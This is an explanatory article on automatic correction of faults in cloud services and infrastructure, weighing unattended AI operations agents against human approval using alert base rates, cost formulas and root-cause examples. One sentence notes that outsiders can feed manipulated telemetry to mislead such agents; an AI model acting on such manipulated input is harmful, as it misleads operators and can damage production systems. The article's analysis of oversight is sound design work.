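# Automatic correction of anomalies in cloud systems and critical infrastructure: when it is safe to act without human approval

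## From an alert to a corrective action

Data centres, power grids, pipelines and waterworks have instruments that measure their condition. In automatic correction, a computer, or an electromechanical device in older installations, reads these measurements, detects an abnormal condition and changes the running system in response. Any such change, from restarting one program to disconnecting a power line that feeds a town, is a corrective action. A corrective action that runs without a person approving it first is an unattended action. Automatic correction is older than computing. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current without human approval.

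Software can now do more of the work of responding to an alert. Since about 2023, engineers have been connecting large language models to the tools that run cloud services. The resulting programs, called operations agents here, can investigate a failure and then act on it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 records, from research papers to technical standards, to see whether the safeguards around such programs keep pace with the authority that operators give them. It found fairly strong evidence for programs that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for programs that change settings or act in a closed loop.

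Old and new systems follow roughly the same loop. They measure, detect an anomaly, find its cause, choose an action, run it and check the result.

### The loop in an online shop

A large online shop consists of dozens or hundreds of *services*, separate programs that each do one job, such as showing the catalogue or taking the payment, and that call one another over a network. Each service runs as several identical copies, or *replicas*, on different machines, so that if one fails, the others can take over its work. Many companies manage replicas with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts them across a group of machines and replaces any that stop. For example, if an engineer specifies that the payment service should have six replicas and only five are running, Kubernetes starts another without human approval.

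Suppose the shop's engineers release a new version of the payment service one afternoon, and payments slow down. The services continuously report telemetry: response times, error counts, logs, and traces that follow one customer's request from service to service. A detector compares these measurements with what is normal. The simplest detector is a threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, gives the example of an alarm on a login system that fires after 15 failures in 20 minutes, and suggests tightening it to 3 failures in 5 minutes. The tighter rule warns earlier but will also fire on more harmless blips.

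Next, an engineer or an automated agent has to find the cause. Payments could be slow because of the new release, a rush of customers, a failing machine or an overloaded database two services away. An on-call engineer has to piece the answer together from logs, deployment histories and several monitoring tools. AWS, which sells an automated alternative, says this routinely takes hours. In the worked example from Bilal and colleagues, an agent fetches the list of recent changes, then runs a few queries to distinguish between the possible causes.

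The choice of action depends on the cause. A *rollback* returns the service to its previous version, which helps if the release is at fault but not if the problem is a rush of customers. Extra replicas can handle the rush, though they may not help with a faulty release. A *failover* moves the work to a standby copy, perhaps in another data centre, and suits a failing machine. If the evidence points to the release, the procedure that Bilal and colleagues describe first subjects the rollback to automatic policy checks, then applies it to a small part of the system, with conditions that reverse it if things get worse. The procedure ends with another check of the response times.

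### The loop in a pumping station

A water pumping station goes through the same steps with older equipment. *Sensors* turn physical quantities, such as water-main pressure or motor current, into signals. A *controller*, usually a small industrial computer, reads the signals many times a second and sets pumps and valves according to a fixed program. A *protective relay* detects electrical faults and signals a circuit breaker to open.

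Debris jams one of the pumps. The motor stalls and its current climbs to several times the normal value. The relay compares the measured current with a threshold and, once the current has stayed above it for a set time, trips the breaker before the motor burns out. The pressure in the main starts to fall. The controller detects the drop, starts the standby pump (the waterworks equivalent of a failover) and monitors the pressure until it returns to its target. An alarm then tells the operator in the control room what has happened.

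The station has almost no diagnosis step. Its equipment didn't determine why the current rose, because the station's designers had decided years earlier that a current that high for that long means a problem in this motor's circuit, and that the right response is to disconnect the motor whatever the problem is. Power engineers apply the same principle to whole grids, dividing them into zones with their own relays so that a fault in one zone disconnects that zone and as little else as possible. The shop's engineers have to find the cause before they act, because slow payments fit half a dozen causes that call for different actions.

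### Mitigation and repair

The rollback and the switch to the standby pump are mitigations, which stop the harm whether or not anyone knows the root cause. The new version of the payment service still has its bug, and the first pump is still jammed. A repair removes the root cause, so here a programmer has to correct the code and a mechanic has to clear the pump.

Two examples from AWS show how a quick mitigation can differ from a remedy for the underlying problem. When a database runs out of write capacity and throttles requests, the suggested mitigation is to buy more capacity, which takes effect quickly. In the second example, the database's layout doesn't match the queries from the shop's software, so every query has to search the entire table. The remedy is a new index, which by AWS's figures would cut response times from between 2,500 and 3,500 milliseconds to under 100. An operator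 who only added capacity in the second case would keep paying for it while the defect remained.

Sometimes a mitigation is enough. When lightning strikes near an overhead power line, the current can arc across an insulator. A relay trips the breaker, the arc goes out, and a moment later an automatic device recloses the breaker on a healthy line. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary like this, so automatic reclosing works well on them. The same action is harmful on an underground cable, where almost every fault is permanent. Reclosing would only add to the damage, and a crew has to dig.

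Most unattended actions are mitigations, which is reasonable because speed matters most while customers or equipment are being harmed. But mitigating an incident may leave the underlying fault in place, so the number of incidents mitigated doesn't show how many faults were repaired. A restart that removes a symptom can also erase the evidence an engineer needs to find its cause.

### How much the person does

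*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the ten-level scale usually used to describe the person's role, building on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. Five levels are enough for the systems discussed here.

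| Degree | What happens after the alert | With the slow payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | A person works out what to do | The engineer on call gets a message that payments are slow |
| Recommends | The system names an action and a person carries it out | The message adds that a rollback would probably help |
| Acts after approval | The system prepares the action and waits | The engineer presses a button and the rollback runs |
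| Acts unless vetoed | The action runs after a delay unless a person stops it | The rollback starts in five minutes unless the engineer cancels it |
| Acts unattended | The action runs at once | The engineer reads about the rollback in the morning |

Approval and veto both let an engineer block an action, but if the engineer is asleep, an action that needs approval doesn't run, while one that is only subject to veto does.

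Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A team may fully automate the gathering and analysis but leave the choice to an engineer, so describing a system as "70 percent automated" gives an operator very little information. They judged a design mainly by its effect on the people working with it, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and the loss of their skills. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. These two become the main criteria when a system acts unattended, because nobody reviews its choice before it is carried out.

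The scale leaves open what the system can touch. Bilal and colleagues fill that gap by describing each rung $k$ of a ladder of autonomy as

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\ \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\ \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools the agent may use to look at the system, $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}$ the set it may use to change it, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ the set of checks it cannot bypass, human approval among them. Two agents may both act unattended while one can only restart a test server and the other can redirect a country's network traffic.

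Commercial products now cover much of this range. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineer) Agent has been generally available since March 2026 (Reimling, 2026, *Hitzefrei for On-Call*) and has both an approval mode and an autonomous mode. Amazon's counterpart became generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026) and gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026 (AWS, *What's new*). This ability is off by default, and even when it is on, the operator must approve every change.

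Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested Amazon's agent on a demonstration network with a deliberate fault. The agent traced a lost connection to a missing network route and asked for permission to add it. Takayama approved the change, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. In a second scenario, the agent diagnosed a blocked database connection and drew up a plan, but could not carry it out because it required an operation that Amazon does not let the agent perform.

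The name of a mode does not show exactly which decisions a person makes. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an approval mode in which the agent needs approval to change Azure infrastructure, such as for a restart that may interrupt a service for 30 to 60 seconds, but not to send an email or post a message. In autonomous mode, the agent must still request temporary access from a person if it lacks the necessary permission. Operators also cannot rely on the default, because it can change. In March 2026, Microsoft listed approval as the default for incident response plans. By June, the listed default was autonomous, although the same document recommended approval for incidents in production, the systems that customers use.

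### Rules, learned models and agents

The simplest automation follows a fixed rule, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Operators of computer systems keep *runbooks*, written procedures for known kinds of incident, and have turned many of them into scripts. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes scripts as rigid because they run the same action whatever the context. This rigidity limits their usefulness but helps with safety, because an engineer can read the rule, list everything it will ever do and test each item before it goes into service.

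Some learned models estimate what is normal from past data. A model fitted to months of telemetry can flag traffic at 4 a.m. that would be ordinary at noon, which a single threshold would miss. Other models rank likely causes or forecast demand. These models generally output a score or a ranking, which triggers a fixed rule or goes to a person. Engineers can measure how often such a model is wrong on past incidents, but they usually cannot read it to see why it produced a result, as they can with a rule.

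An operations agent puts a language model in charge of the sequence. The model can query logs, read runbooks and old tickets, form and test explanations, and write the command to carry out the action. According to Microsoft's *Incident management*, the company's agent also determines whether the alert was false and whether any action is needed. It may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another, which Microsoft presents as the main advantage over scripts. This flexibility also makes the agent harder to check in advance. Microsoft's agent can run any operation that Azure's command-line tool offers, subject to its permissions, so no engineer can review everything it might do. Bilal and colleagues list new ways such agents can fail, including wrong diagnoses, stale evidence, unsafe use of tools, and text that manipulates the model's instructions.

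Real installations mix the three. A learned model may raise the alert, an agent may investigate it, and a fixed rule may forbid the agent to touch the payment database. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself a job that people used to do, which covers all three. The interesting difference between them is how well an engineer can predict their behaviour, and agents, the newest kind, are the least predictable.

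### Safe compared with what?

No corrective action is safe in the abstract. When an alert arrives, the operator has three courses: do nothing, ask a person, or let the system act at once. Each has an expected harm, and an unattended action deserves to be called safe when

$$H_{\text{act}} < H_{\text{nothing}} \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{act}} \le H_{\text{ask}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{nothing}}$ is the harm from leaving the condition alone. It may be zero, since some faults clear by themselves and some alerts are false. $H_{\text{act}}$ is the harm the fault does before the action takes effect, plus the harm from false remediation, an action that fails to help or makes matters worse. $H_{\text{ask}}$ is the harm that builds up while the person wakes, reads and decides, plus the harm from the person's mistakes.

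Arguments about automation often go wrong by making only one of these comparisons. A vendor may show that an agent beats doing nothing without showing that it beats an engineer who answers in four minutes. Critics who point to an agent's blunders still have to show that a tired engineer would have made fewer. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses keep a person in the loop for critical decisions, and that many users think this defeats the purpose because the agents are constantly waiting for someone.

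The harm from waiting for a person's approval depends on the fault. A short circuit can wreck equipment in less than a second, so for the protective relay, asking a person amounts to doing nothing, and acting only has to be better than that. Safety shutdown systems in industrial plants are based on similar reasoning. The shop loses some sales during a few minutes of slow payments, so there an automatic action has to be compared both with doing nothing and with asking a person. If a disk will be full in three days, waiting for an answer does almost no harm, so an unattended action has to be at least as good as what a rested engineer would do with time to think.

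Even the action with the lowest expected harm can carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose an automatic failover saves ten minutes of downtime in most incidents but takes an entire online shop offline for a day once every several years. Its expected harm may still be the lowest. The shop might accept that risk, but the operator of a hospital's water supply should not, and would also want a limit on the worst harm the action can do, whatever its average.

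## How likely an alert is to be right, and how likely it must be

The harm that acting without human approval can do depends first on whether there is a fault. Because faults are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose a detector checks the online shop's payment service once a minute. A fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 one-minute windows, or about one window a week. The detector fires in 95% of the windows with a fault and in 0.1% of the windows without one. Over 10,000 windows it produces 0.95 true alerts on average, and 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10, false ones. The chance that a given alert is true is

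$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.001\times 0.9999}\approx 8.7\%.$$

A script that restarted the service at every alert would restart a healthy service about ten times a week. Catching every fault, rather than 95% of them, would raise the share of alerts that are right only to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms by 90% instead would raise it to 49%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about programs that watch computers for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits their usefulness. For an alarm to be strong evidence of an intrusion, the rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson thought might be unattainable. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that support this conclusion. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, were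 true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. An automatic response to one of those alerts would have blocked somebody's ordinary work.

The problem grows with the number of measurements. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates the effect for a one-megawatt installation with 100,000 measurement channels. Testing each channel once a second makes 8.64 billion tests a day, so to get only one false alert every ten days, each test must give a false alert less than once in 86 billion times. If the noise follows a normal curve, the threshold has to be 6.79 standard deviations from the mean. A fault that shifted a reading by three standard deviations would then go unnoticed for almost four hours on average. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations would catch the fault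 sooner but produce about 270 false alerts a second. Because no single threshold works at this scale, the study recommends layers: fixed limits for immediate danger, rules about how long a deviation lasts to protect components, and combinations of measurements for diagnosis.

### Repetition and a second signal

A persistence rule suppresses an alert until it has lasted for a set time. Suppose the payment detector must fire in two successive minutes, and its errors in each minute are independent. False alarms fall from 1 in 1,000 windows to 1 in a million, while the chance of catching a fault that lasts through both minutes falls only from 95% to 90%. The share of alerts that are true rises from 8.7% to 98.9%, but each alert comes one minute later.

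That result depends mostly on assuming that false alarms are independent from one minute to the next, but real false alarms tend to come in runs. A backup job that slows the service in one minute is usually still running in the next. If half of all false alarms last into a second minute, the same rule raises the share of true alerts only to about 15%.

A second detector that watches something different, such as the number of failed payments, avoids the delay, and it doesn't have to be very good. If it catches 80% of faults and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy windows, it would be right on its own about once in 600 alerts. But requiring both detectors to fire raises the share of true alerts from 8.7% to 60%. This assumes that they don't fail for the same reason, but detectors that read the same log file often do.

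Requiring an anomaly to persist before raising an alert can delay the alert by more than a minute. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a service that should answer 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days, which leaves an "error budget" of 0.1% that may fail. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Requiring the rate to stay high for an hour removes most of these alerts, but a total outage then also goes unreported for an hour, during which it uses 140% of the month's error budget. Even with a ten-minute requirement, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers the alert, because the ten-minute count restarts at each recovery.

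Google recommends averaging the failure rate over two windows, one hour and five minutes, and alerting only when both averages exceed 14.4 times the permitted rate. The long window screens out brief failures, and the short one confirms that the fault is still going on. A severe fault raises the averages faster than a mild one, so a total outage triggers an alert in under a minute. Even that is too slow for a service with a 99.999% target, because a total outage would use up the downtime it is permitted in a month in 26 seconds, which is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data.

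### Why published detector scores mislead

To do this arithmetic for a real detector, an operator needs its detection rate and false-alarm rate, but published scores are a poor source for either.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examines the data sets researchers usually use to compare detectors and finds that many of the test problems are trivial. In the Yahoo benchmark, the most cited of these data sets, a single line of code, with settings chosen for each series, solved 316 of the 367 series. For 193 of them, the code only had to flag any jump between readings above a fixed size. Other series had wrong labels, or had anomalies near the end of the recording, which favours a detector that guesses late. The paper also describes a pump that weakens over ten nights and spoils a batch each night. Counting detected anomalies gives the same score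 to a detector that catches only the first night, saving ten batches, as to one that catches only the last, saving one.

They built a replacement archive of 250 series with one anomaly in each. Detectors perform much worse on it. The best baseline listed in *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) scores 72.8 out of 100 on this archive, and the next best scores 56.8.

The benchmarks also contain far too many faults. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists five widely used test sets in which between 4% and 13% of the readings are anomalous. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025) likewise assumes 4% when it estimates what detectors cost a cloud service. If 5% of windows contained a fault, 98% of the payment detector's alerts would be right, but in service, where faults are rarer, the same error rates mean that only 8.7%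 are.

Researchers usually report a detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alerts that are true) with recall (the share of anomalous readings the detector catches). For years most of them first applied *point adjustment*, which counts a whole anomaly as caught if the detector fires at any moment during it. They reasoned that a single alert is enough to call an engineer. But this method can give random alerts a high score. Suppose anomalies make up 5% of the data and each lasts 1,000 readings. A program that fires at random on 1% of readings has an F1 score of 0.02 without point adjustment. With it, the score is 0.91, because the program is almost certain to fire at least once during each anomaly (the chance of missing one is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000).

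Kim and colleagues showed that random scores like these beat most of the leading detectors of the time. They also found that without the adjustment, an untrained neural network did about as well as the trained ones. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores, but with a warning and alongside two stricter scores.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark with 1,070 curated series and 40 detectors. Its main ranking uses VUS-PR, a measure that averages over all alert thresholds and gives partial credit to alerts that come slightly early or late. Statistical methods took more than half of the top twelve places on single-channel data, ahead of most neural networks, but neural networks did better on data with several channels.

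Two studies from 2026 tested whether the newer measures can be trusted. In one of them, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how far an alert could be from the anomaly and still receive credit under VUS-PR. Widening the tolerance from 0 to 128 time steps raised the average score of a random detector from 0.03 to 0.16. Detectors with sharply timed alerts fell from an average rank of about 3 to about 12, while those with responses spread over time rose from about 12 to 4. Under a corrected measure that subtracts the score expected by chance, two large pretrained forecasting models, TimesFM and Chronos, came first and second. So the best detector depends partly on how late an alert may come, which differs between a stalled motor and a disk that is slowly filling up.

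*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) examines a different weakness, the habit of running a detector many times and reporting the best run. After a single run, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series under any of the newer measures tested. With the best of 41 skill-free attempts, that share rose to 98% for one popular measure, but only to 8% for VUS-PR. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it was chosen from.

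Even when the scores are sound, most of these comparisons average over all thresholds or pick the best one afterwards, whereas an unattended action runs at one threshold set in advance. Better evidence would be a weekly count of false alarms at that threshold, on the operator's own telemetry, over months that include new releases and public holidays.

### False alarms that have a cause

Many false alarms have a specific cause, and waiting to see whether the alert persists or collecting more of the same data will not remove them. The arithmetic so far does not account for this because it treats false alarms as random.

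Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, gives three reasons why a reading may look wrong: the physical process changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the software. A falling pressure reading at the pumping station may come from a stalled pump, a drifting gauge or a faulty data link, and starting the standby pump helps only in the first case. Using one channel of measurements, Klymenko's method caught 96.3% of 2,942 artificial faults and attributed 91.2% of those to the right kind of cause. However, it attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the sensor.

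A pressure gauge that slowly drifts downwards produces the same readings as a slow fall in pressure, so a better algorithm would not have helped much. Adding a second channel that measured a rate raised correct attribution to 99.0% overall. For instance, if a water tank's level gauge shows the level falling while the inflow and outflow meters balance, the gauge is probably at fault. For the same reason, plants often install several sensors for one quantity and go by the majority.

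These tests also show how much worse a detector can perform outside the laboratory. The method gave 0.22 false alarms an hour on the artificial data, 3.6 when Klymenko injected the faults into recorded industrial signals, and 46 on an independent benchmark. The benchmark rate is more than 1,000 a day, four times that of a much simpler statistical rule on the same data.

A sensor fault can cause a fault in the process if a controller acts on the false reading. In its chemical-process tests, *OperAItor* (2026) introduced an error into a reactor's pressure sensor 15 minutes into a run. The monitor confirmed a fault within a minute, because the pressure reading no longer matched the other measurements. At about 47 minutes the process began to look abnormal, because the control system had been responding to the false reading. An automatic correction based only on these later readings would have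 treated the effects of the control system's earlier actions.

Changes to the system cause false alarms too. If a new release makes every payment take 50 milliseconds longer, a detector that learned the earlier payment times may fire continuously on a healthy service. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. More than 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure. Engineers had written the rules by hand, often with fixed thresholds, and the company tended to treat them as valid indefinitely, even as traffic and software changed. The engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 improvements to the rules that language models proposed.

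Yu and colleagues also found surges of alerts every night when machines restarted on schedule. Such surges are dangerous for automatic correction because alerts with a common cause can easily be mistaken for independent evidence of a serious fault. If 1,000 servers each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given minute, and the alarms were independent, about one server would raise a false alarm in a typical minute, and all 1,000 would almost never do so together. Simultaneous alerts from all 1,000 would therefore show that the servers have something in common, but that might be a scheduled restart, a wrong clock or a defect in the monitoring software. A script that restarts any server that raises an alert would then restart the whole fleet.

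Outsiders can also mislead operations agents by influencing telemetry. But in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues found that sanitising the telemetry reliably blocked this in their tests.

### When acting beats asking

How likely an action has to be right depends on what a mistake would cost and what a person would add. Six quantities are enough for a first estimate, with all harms in the same unit, say hundreds of dollars:

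- $q$ is the chance that the proposed action is right;
- $H$ is the harm it does if it is wrong;
- $L$ is the loss per minute while a fault continues;
- $T$ is the number of minutes a person adds;
- $c$ is the cost of that person's attention;
- $m$ is the share of wrong actions that the person approves anyway.

The chance $q$ is lower than the chance that the alert is true, because the action must also be right for the fault. If 98.9% of alerts are true after the two-minute rule, and a restart is the right response to 90% of such faults, then $q$ is about 0.89.

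If the system acts at once, its expected loss is $(1-q)H$. If it asks, the loss has three parts. When the action is right, the delay costs $LT$, which contributes $qLT$ on average. The interruption costs $c$ every time. And the person lets some wrong actions through, which contributes $(1-q)mH$. Acting is better when

$$(1-q)H < qLT + c + (1-q)mH,$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$(1-q)(1-m)H < qLT + c.$$

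The left side is the harm the person would prevent, and the right side is the loss from involving them. The formula assumes that the person never rejects a correct action, so it understates this loss if they sometimes do.

Take $q=0.9$, $m=0.3$, $L=2$, $T=10$ and $c=1$. The right side is $0.9\times2\times10+1=19$. If a wrong action does harm of $H=500$, the left side is $0.1\times0.7\times500=35$, so the system should ask. If $H=100$, the left side is 7 and the system should act. Solving for $q$ gives the confidence at which the two choices break even:

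$$q^{*}=\frac{(1-m)H-c}{(1-m)H+LT}.$$

This threshold is about 94% for $H=500$ and 77% for $H=100$, so a proposed action with $q=0.89$ can run unattended when $H=100$ but not when $H=500$.

The loss per minute can change the limit on $H$ more than any plausible improvement in the detector. With $L=200$ instead of 2, and $q$ back at 0.9, acting is better than asking for any $H$ up to about 25,700. With a loss per minute near zero, as for a disk that will be full in three days, $H$ has to be below about 14. The harm $H$ depends on the action, so of two actions equally likely to succeed, one may be safe to run without approval and the other not. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, a temporary store of recent results. Both may have a 70% chance of success,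 but the restart affects far more of the system and is much harder to undo. With $q=0.7$, $L$ back at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the rule allows an action to run unattended only if $H$ is below about 71, which may well be true of clearing a cache.

### Doing nothing and waiting for evidence

The rule compares only two choices, so it can give absurd results. If the person approves everything, $m$ is 1 and the left side is zero, so the rule favors acting however doubtful the action is. This shows only that asking this person is useless, and acting must still be better than doing nothing.

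Suppose a fault would last 60 minutes if nobody intervened. Doing nothing then costs $60qL$ on average. The fourth choice is to hold back and look for more evidence. In the formula, an automatic check is like a person with a different $T$, $m$ and $c$. Take one that needs two minutes, costs nobody's attention, lets 20% of wrong actions through and never stops a right one. With the other numbers as before, the expected losses are:

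| Situation | Act at once | Ask | Check for two minutes | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0.9$, $H=500$ | 50 | 34 | 13.6 | 108 |
| $q=0.9$, $H=100$ | 10 | 22 | 5.6 | 108 |
| $q=0.087$, $H=100$ | 91.3 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 10.4 |

The bottom row is the raw payment alert from the beginning, on the generous assumption that the action is right whenever the alert is true. Doing nothing is the best of the four choices, even better than asking a person, because someone who approves 30% of wrong actions does a lot of damage when nine out of ten proposals are wrong. An alert this weak shouldn't come with a restart button. But waiting one more minute and acting only if the alert repeats would reduce the loss from 10.4 to about 0.8, if the errors in successive minutes are independent.

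*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly analyses policies that wait before responding to a signal, because responding to every signal is wasteful when intruders are rare and ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. Each minute of waiting adds $qL$ to the expected loss, so waiting is worthwhile only while further evidence is likely to change the decision.

### The reject option and learning to defer

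The rule is a relative of a much older one. In work on machines that read printed characters, published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow asked when a machine should decline to classify a character and leave it to a person. This is called the reject option. If an error costs $H$ and a rejection costs a fixed $c$, the machine should go ahead only when

$$q > 1-\frac{c}{H}.$$

Setting $m$ and $T$ to zero in the act-or-ask rule gives the same result. With $c=1$ and $H=100$, Chow's threshold is 99%. The threshold of 77% found above is much lower because a service loses money while it waits for an answer, and the person who answers can be wrong.

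Chow's rule uses only the machine's own uncertainty. *Learning to defer*, a more recent branch of machine learning, also accounts for the person's errors. A program uses past cases to learn when its own choices tend to be wrong and when the person's do, and it hands over the cases that the person is likely to handle better. If $m$ for the engineer on call is 0.1 for a network fault and 0.6 for a database fault, it makes sense to ask about the network fault more readily.

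Dai and colleagues' system chooses among the same four courses: run an action, pass the incident to a person, wait for evidence or deliberately do nothing. In training, the operator sets a limit on the average rate of false remediation. On a test application of 41 services, tightening that limit from 20% to 5% lowered the actual rate from 16.2% to 7.8%, but raised the share of decisions passed to a person from 18.4% to 48.2%, as Chow's rule would predict. The actual rate at the stricter setting was still above 5%, so setting a limit in training does not guarantee that the system will stay within it in use.

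The system also learned to ask less often when the engineers on call were busy. The rule supports this, since a busy engineer takes longer and has less attention to spare, which raises $T$ and $c$. But engineers are busiest during large outages, when a wrong action can do the most harm. A system that adjusts for workload without also adjusting $H$ will act without approval most readily during those outages.

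### Where averages fail

Every quantity in the rule is an average, and the average of $H$ can hide a rare disaster. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong actions do harm of 50, and one does harm of 50,050. The mean is 100, so with the earlier numbers the system should act under the rule. If one action in ten is wrong, the disaster happens about once in 10,000 actions. A company that runs ten actions a day would expect it roughly every three years, and there is a 69% chance that a year of records doesn't include one. An operator who estimated $H$ from such a year would get 50 instead of 100 and think that acting is safer than it is.

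Where such a disaster would be intolerable, as with the hospital's water supply, the action needs a limit on how bad its worst outcome can be, as well as a good average outcome. Dai and colleagues add a second layer of this kind, which rejects any action whose reach, irreversibility or uncertainty exceeds a threshold, however good its expected result.

Averages also mislead when errors happen together. Suppose 100 servers each receive an automatic restart, with $q=0.9$ and $H=100$. If the errors are independent, about ten restarts are wrong and the total harm is about 1,000. If all 100 decisions rely on the same measurement, there is a 10% chance that every restart is wrong. Adding up the individual harms still gives an expected harm of 1,000, but that understates the risk, because the shop can lose ten servers without customers noticing, while losing all 100 at once closes it. $H$ should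 therefore be estimated for the whole batch.

Repeating an action has the same effect over time. Suppose a restart is the right action with probability 0.9, a right restart clears the alert 95% of the time, and a wrong one never does. If the alert is still there after the first restart, the chance that restarting is right has fallen to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1}\approx 31\%.$$

After a second failure, the chance is about 2%. A script that restarts the service every five minutes until the alert clears treats each attempt as if the chance were still 90%.

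## Finding the cause, and acting on the wrong one

A true alert can still lead to the wrong correction. The rule for acting without approval depends on $q$, the chance that the proposed action is right. The earlier example assumed that a restart is the right fix for 90% of true alerts. In a real system, that share depends on how well a person or program has located the fault.

### Why the loudest symptom misleads

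Suppose a disk under the online shop's payment database begins to fail, so that queries take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.1. The database still answers every query correctly, but the payment service times out after one second, so every payment fails. The storefront then tries each failed payment twice more, which triples the traffic. The dashboards now show thousands of errors at the storefront, an overloaded payment service and no errors at the database. A script that restarts the component with the most errors will restart the storefront, even though the fault is in the database's disk.

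Broken components can also show few signs of trouble themselves. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which the storefront and the shopping cart reported errors, but the fault lay in the inventory service, which was refusing connections. The best clue was a message in the cart's log that appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. In other failures, the clue is that a service has stopped receiving calls, which a search for unusually high readings will miss.

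### What a correlation leaves open

Telemetry records which things happen together, but an operator choosing a corrective action needs to know what changing one of them will do.

Say the failing disk is slow in 10% of hours. In those hours, retries overload the payment service's processors 90% of the time, and payments are slow 90% of the time. In all other hours the figures are 5% and 2%. Within each kind of hour, overload and slow payments are independent of each other. Yet over the whole record they look closely linked:

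$$P(\text{slow}\mid\text{overload})=\frac{0.1\times0.9\times0.9+0.9\times0.05\times0.02}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.05}\approx 61\%,$$

while payments are slow in only 3% of the hours without overload. An engineer who saw these figures might write a script that adds replicas until the overload disappears. The result would be

$$P(\text{slow}\mid do(\text{no overload}))=0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.02=10.8\%,$$

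which is the share of slow hours the shop had before. The *do* notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, marks a value that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes. The script removes the overload and leaves the disk as it was.

A different shop, where overloaded processors do slow the payments down, could have exactly the same record of overload and slow payments. In that shop, the script would cut slow hours to 3%. More months of the same two measurements would not distinguish the two shops, but measuring the disk could, and so could an experiment, such as adding replicas for some customers and comparing them with the rest.

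In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described a real case of this confusion. Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results for each prompt in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. When the servers lose the cache, they have to redo much of that work, and the graphs show the number of requests roughly doubling when the errors appear. Palcuie said that the company's model, Claude, concluded from this graph every time that traffic had grown and that Anthropic should add servers, which would not bring back the cache. He had corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in its standing instructions fixed this case but didn't help with the next confusion of the same kind. New colleagues who saw Claude's answer tended to believe it.

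Palcuie also said that people struggle with the same distinction, and that experienced engineers do better mainly because they remember earlier outages. The talk is from early 2026, and models have improved since. But no model can find information in a graph that doesn't contain it, so even a better model has to detect when it needs another measurement.

### Following the calls

Engineers usually look for that other measurement by tracing a failed request. In *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers about this process. The engineers find the slow step in the request's trace, then follow the calls it made down to the deepest abnormal step. Next, they check other replicas and the machines they run on, and compare metrics with logs to see which component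 changed first. In one example, the trace led to a single replica of a recommendation service, but logs from two other replicas showed the same trouble. The fault affected the whole service, so replacing the one suspicious replica would not have fixed it.

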